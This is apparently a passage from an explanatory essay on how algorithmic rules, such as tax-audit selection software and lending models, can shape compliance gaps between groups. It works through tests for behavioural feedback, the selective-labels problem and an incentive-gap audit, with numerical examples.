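Suppose two groups have compliance costs spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, stakes of 1,000 and the same true incentive gap of 0.5. The first group knows the gap, but the second has heard many stories of honest people getting audited and believes it is 0.3. As a result, 50% of the first group and 30% of the second comply, even though the rule, costs and signals are identical. Publishing the two error rates could close this disparity if people believed the figures.

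People's general beliefs about AI can change how they behave, even when they don't know the rule a particular system uses. In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse report a series of studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who thought an AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive or emotional, because they believed AI valued analytical traits. This changes the signal an employer sees, but the studies don't show that anyone became more or less qualified.

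### Telling feedback from a fault in the data

An organisation that finds a compliance gap between groups could distinguish the possible causes by changing one thing at a time. The table compares the results expected under three of them. "True compliance" means compliance measured independently, such as by auditing randomly chosen people.

| Change | Too few records of one group | Records that depend on where the designer looks | Behavioural feedback |
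|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more representative records but keep the rule | The estimated gap moves towards the true one | The estimated gap moves towards the true one | The true gap stays |
| Raise the stakes but keep the rule | True compliance stays the same | True compliance stays the same | True compliance changes |
| Announce a new rule before using it | True compliance stays the same | True compliance stays the same | True compliance changes after the announcement |
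| Introduce a new rule without telling anyone | Only the decisions change | Decisions and records change | True compliance changes once people notice |

Collecting more data is the weakest of these tests, because a gap that remains could come from feedback or from real differences in costs that no rule created. Changing the stakes is more informative, because faulty records give people no reason to behave differently when a fine goes up.

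The size of the response also helps show whether people respond this way. Suppose an authority doubles a fine for two groups whose incentive gaps are 0.5 and 0.05. The gain from complying rises by half the original fine in the first group and a twentieth of it in the second. If the groups have similar costs, compliance should generally rise more in the first. An equal rise in both would suggest that something else caused it, such as publicity about tax evasion, or that people do not know the rule.

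Timing can help rule out trends that were already under way. If a group's compliance had been falling for years before a rule was introduced, the rule cannot explain the earlier fall. But the relevant date is when people learned of the rule. That may be before it takes effect, if the authority announces it in advance, or months after, if people find out only from their neighbours' experience.

A change in who is in the data can also be mistaken for a change in behavior. Suppose a lender tightens its rule and the most reliable borrowers in one group stop applying because they can borrow elsewhere. The repayment rate among applicants falls, although nobody has become less likely to repay. An analyst could detect this by following the same people before and after the rule change, or by measuring compliance in the whole group instead of only among applicants.

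### The outcomes that nobody sees

All of these tests require knowing who complied, but lenders know this only for the applicants they accept, and tax authorities only for the people they audit. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly retraining can go wrong as a result. In its example, every applicant would repay, and 90% of applicants are of one type and 10% of another. The lender's model can treat the types alike or favour the rarer one. If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, retraining would lead the model to treat the types alike and accept everybody. But the lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. If the model starts with a slight preference for the rarer type, the lender accepts only those applicants, sees that they all repay, and retrains towards the strongest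 preference the model allows. It ends up rejecting 90% of applicants, even though they would all have repaid and no one's behaviour has changed.

The paper's remedy is to keep rejected people in the calculation. The lender sets a range for each rejected person's chance of repaying and trains its model against a worst-case estimate within that range. There is a limit on how far the resulting rule can be from the one that complete data would produce, and the limit is tighter when the lender rejects fewer people or can narrow the ranges. In a lending simulation, the method performed almost as well as retraining with complete data.

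Fairness checks have the same problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that a lender that examines only accepted applicants will always find equal true positive rates. Everyone in that sample who repaid was accepted, so the rate is 100% in each group.

Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions can also hide a gap. The paper shows that when a lender compares two groups' compliance rates this way,

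measured gap = true gap + (r₁ × e₁ − r₀ × e₀),

where r is the share of each group that the lender rejects and e is how much the predictions overstate compliance among those rejected. Suppose 50% of group 1 and 54% of group 0 would repay, and the predictions overstate repayment by 10 percentage points among rejected people in both. If the lender rejects 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, it will estimate a repayment rate of 56% for each. The predictions are equally wrong for both groups, but the lender relies on them three times as often for group 1.

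The paper's method corrects the error by estimating it from similar people whom the lender accepted in the past. This requires the lender to have accepted a few people of every kind, so some decisions must involve chance. In partly simulated tests, the method was about as fair as one given every outcome.

Human employers have the same difficulty. In the experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe, Purple workers began investing more as soon as their costs fell. Employers took about ten more rounds to start hiring more of them, because they could not see the investments of workers they turned down. *Experience-Based Discrimination*, a study in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, models the long-run result. Employers who have good early experiences with a group hire more of its members, which corrects any excessive optimism. Those who have bad early experiences hire fewer,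 so they learn less and may keep a mistaken belief indefinitely.

An organisation could mistake this for behavioural feedback unless it also collected outcomes from a random sample.

### An incentive-gap audit

Penn and Patty argue that the usual statistical criteria give little guidance on tradeoffs because they leave out how harm grows with mistakes and how people will respond. An auditor could partly address this by also reporting each group's gain from complying, which is the stakes multiplied by the incentive gap.

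Suppose a tax authority audits 1,000 randomly chosen returns from each of two groups. It also runs its selection software on these returns to see which ones the software would not have selected. The stakes are 1,000 for everyone.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest returns in the sample | 600 | 200 |
| Honest returns that the software would leave alone | 480 (80%) | 70 (35%) |
| Dishonest returns in the sample | 400 | 800 |
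| Dishonest returns that the software would leave alone | 120 (30%) | 40 (5%) |
| Accuracy | 76% | 83% |
| Incentive gap | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Gain from complying | 500 | 300 |

The last row shows that honesty is worth 200 less to members of group B. Allowing for chance in the sample, the difference is probably between about 110 and 290. Checking only accuracy would suggest instead that the software works better for group B.

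The random sample is essential. If the authority knew the truth only about the returns that its software selected, it would not know how many of the other 600 returns in group A and 110 in group B were honest. The incentive gap could then be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.83 in group A and from −0.13 to 0.46 in group B, so the authority could not tell which group had more reason to comply.

The auditor also has to measure the stakes. The table assumes that an audit is equally bad for everybody. If it costs an honest person 200 and a dishonest one 1,000, as in an earlier version of the tax example, the gain from complying is 660 in group A and 820 in group B. This reverses the ranking, because the software catches nearly all of group B's cheats and its many mistakes about honest people now do less harm. An auditor should therefore publish the two error rates and the assumed stakes alongside the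 final figure.

The auditor can use the same sample to predict the effect of a new rule before anyone has responded, as long as the rule does not also change how people disguise their returns. If the old software would have given both groups an incentive gap of 0.5, the new software has reduced group B's gain from 500 to 300 and left group A's unchanged. If there is behavioural feedback, honest reporting should then fall in group B only.

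The figure cannot show how large the fall will be, since that depends on how many people are close to indifferent. It also doesn't show what people believe, but a survey could ask how likely they think an audit is for an honest person and for a cheat. Realistic audit rates also make sampling harder. When software selects only one return in a hundred, it usually leaves alone nearly all honest returns and nearly all dishonest ones. The shares left alone are then so close that a random sample of 1,000 would be too small to compare the two groups.

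### The missing field study

None of these studies shows a deployed classifier widening a compliance gap through incentives alone. The studies that isolate incentives don't involve a deployed algorithm, and the study of IRS audits examines one but doesn't measure how taxpayers responded.

A tax authority could supply the missing evidence when it introduces new software for selecting audits. It would first calculate each group's incentive gap under the old and new rules. It would then choose at random which regions get the software first, and tell taxpayers there how the rule has changed. Finally, it would measure honesty in every region with random audits, which do not depend on the software. Lending would be a worse setting for this test, because a refused loan or a default can itself make someone less able to repay, whatever their incentives.

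The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose honest reporting stays at 50% in one group and the new rule lowers it from 25% to 17% in the other, as in the tax example. To have an 80% chance of detecting the wider gap, the authority would need about 1,000 random audits in each group under each rule. If honest reporting fell by two percentage points instead, it would need about 17,000 in each group under each rule. Both numbers would be higher if taxpayers in the same region tend to behave alike.
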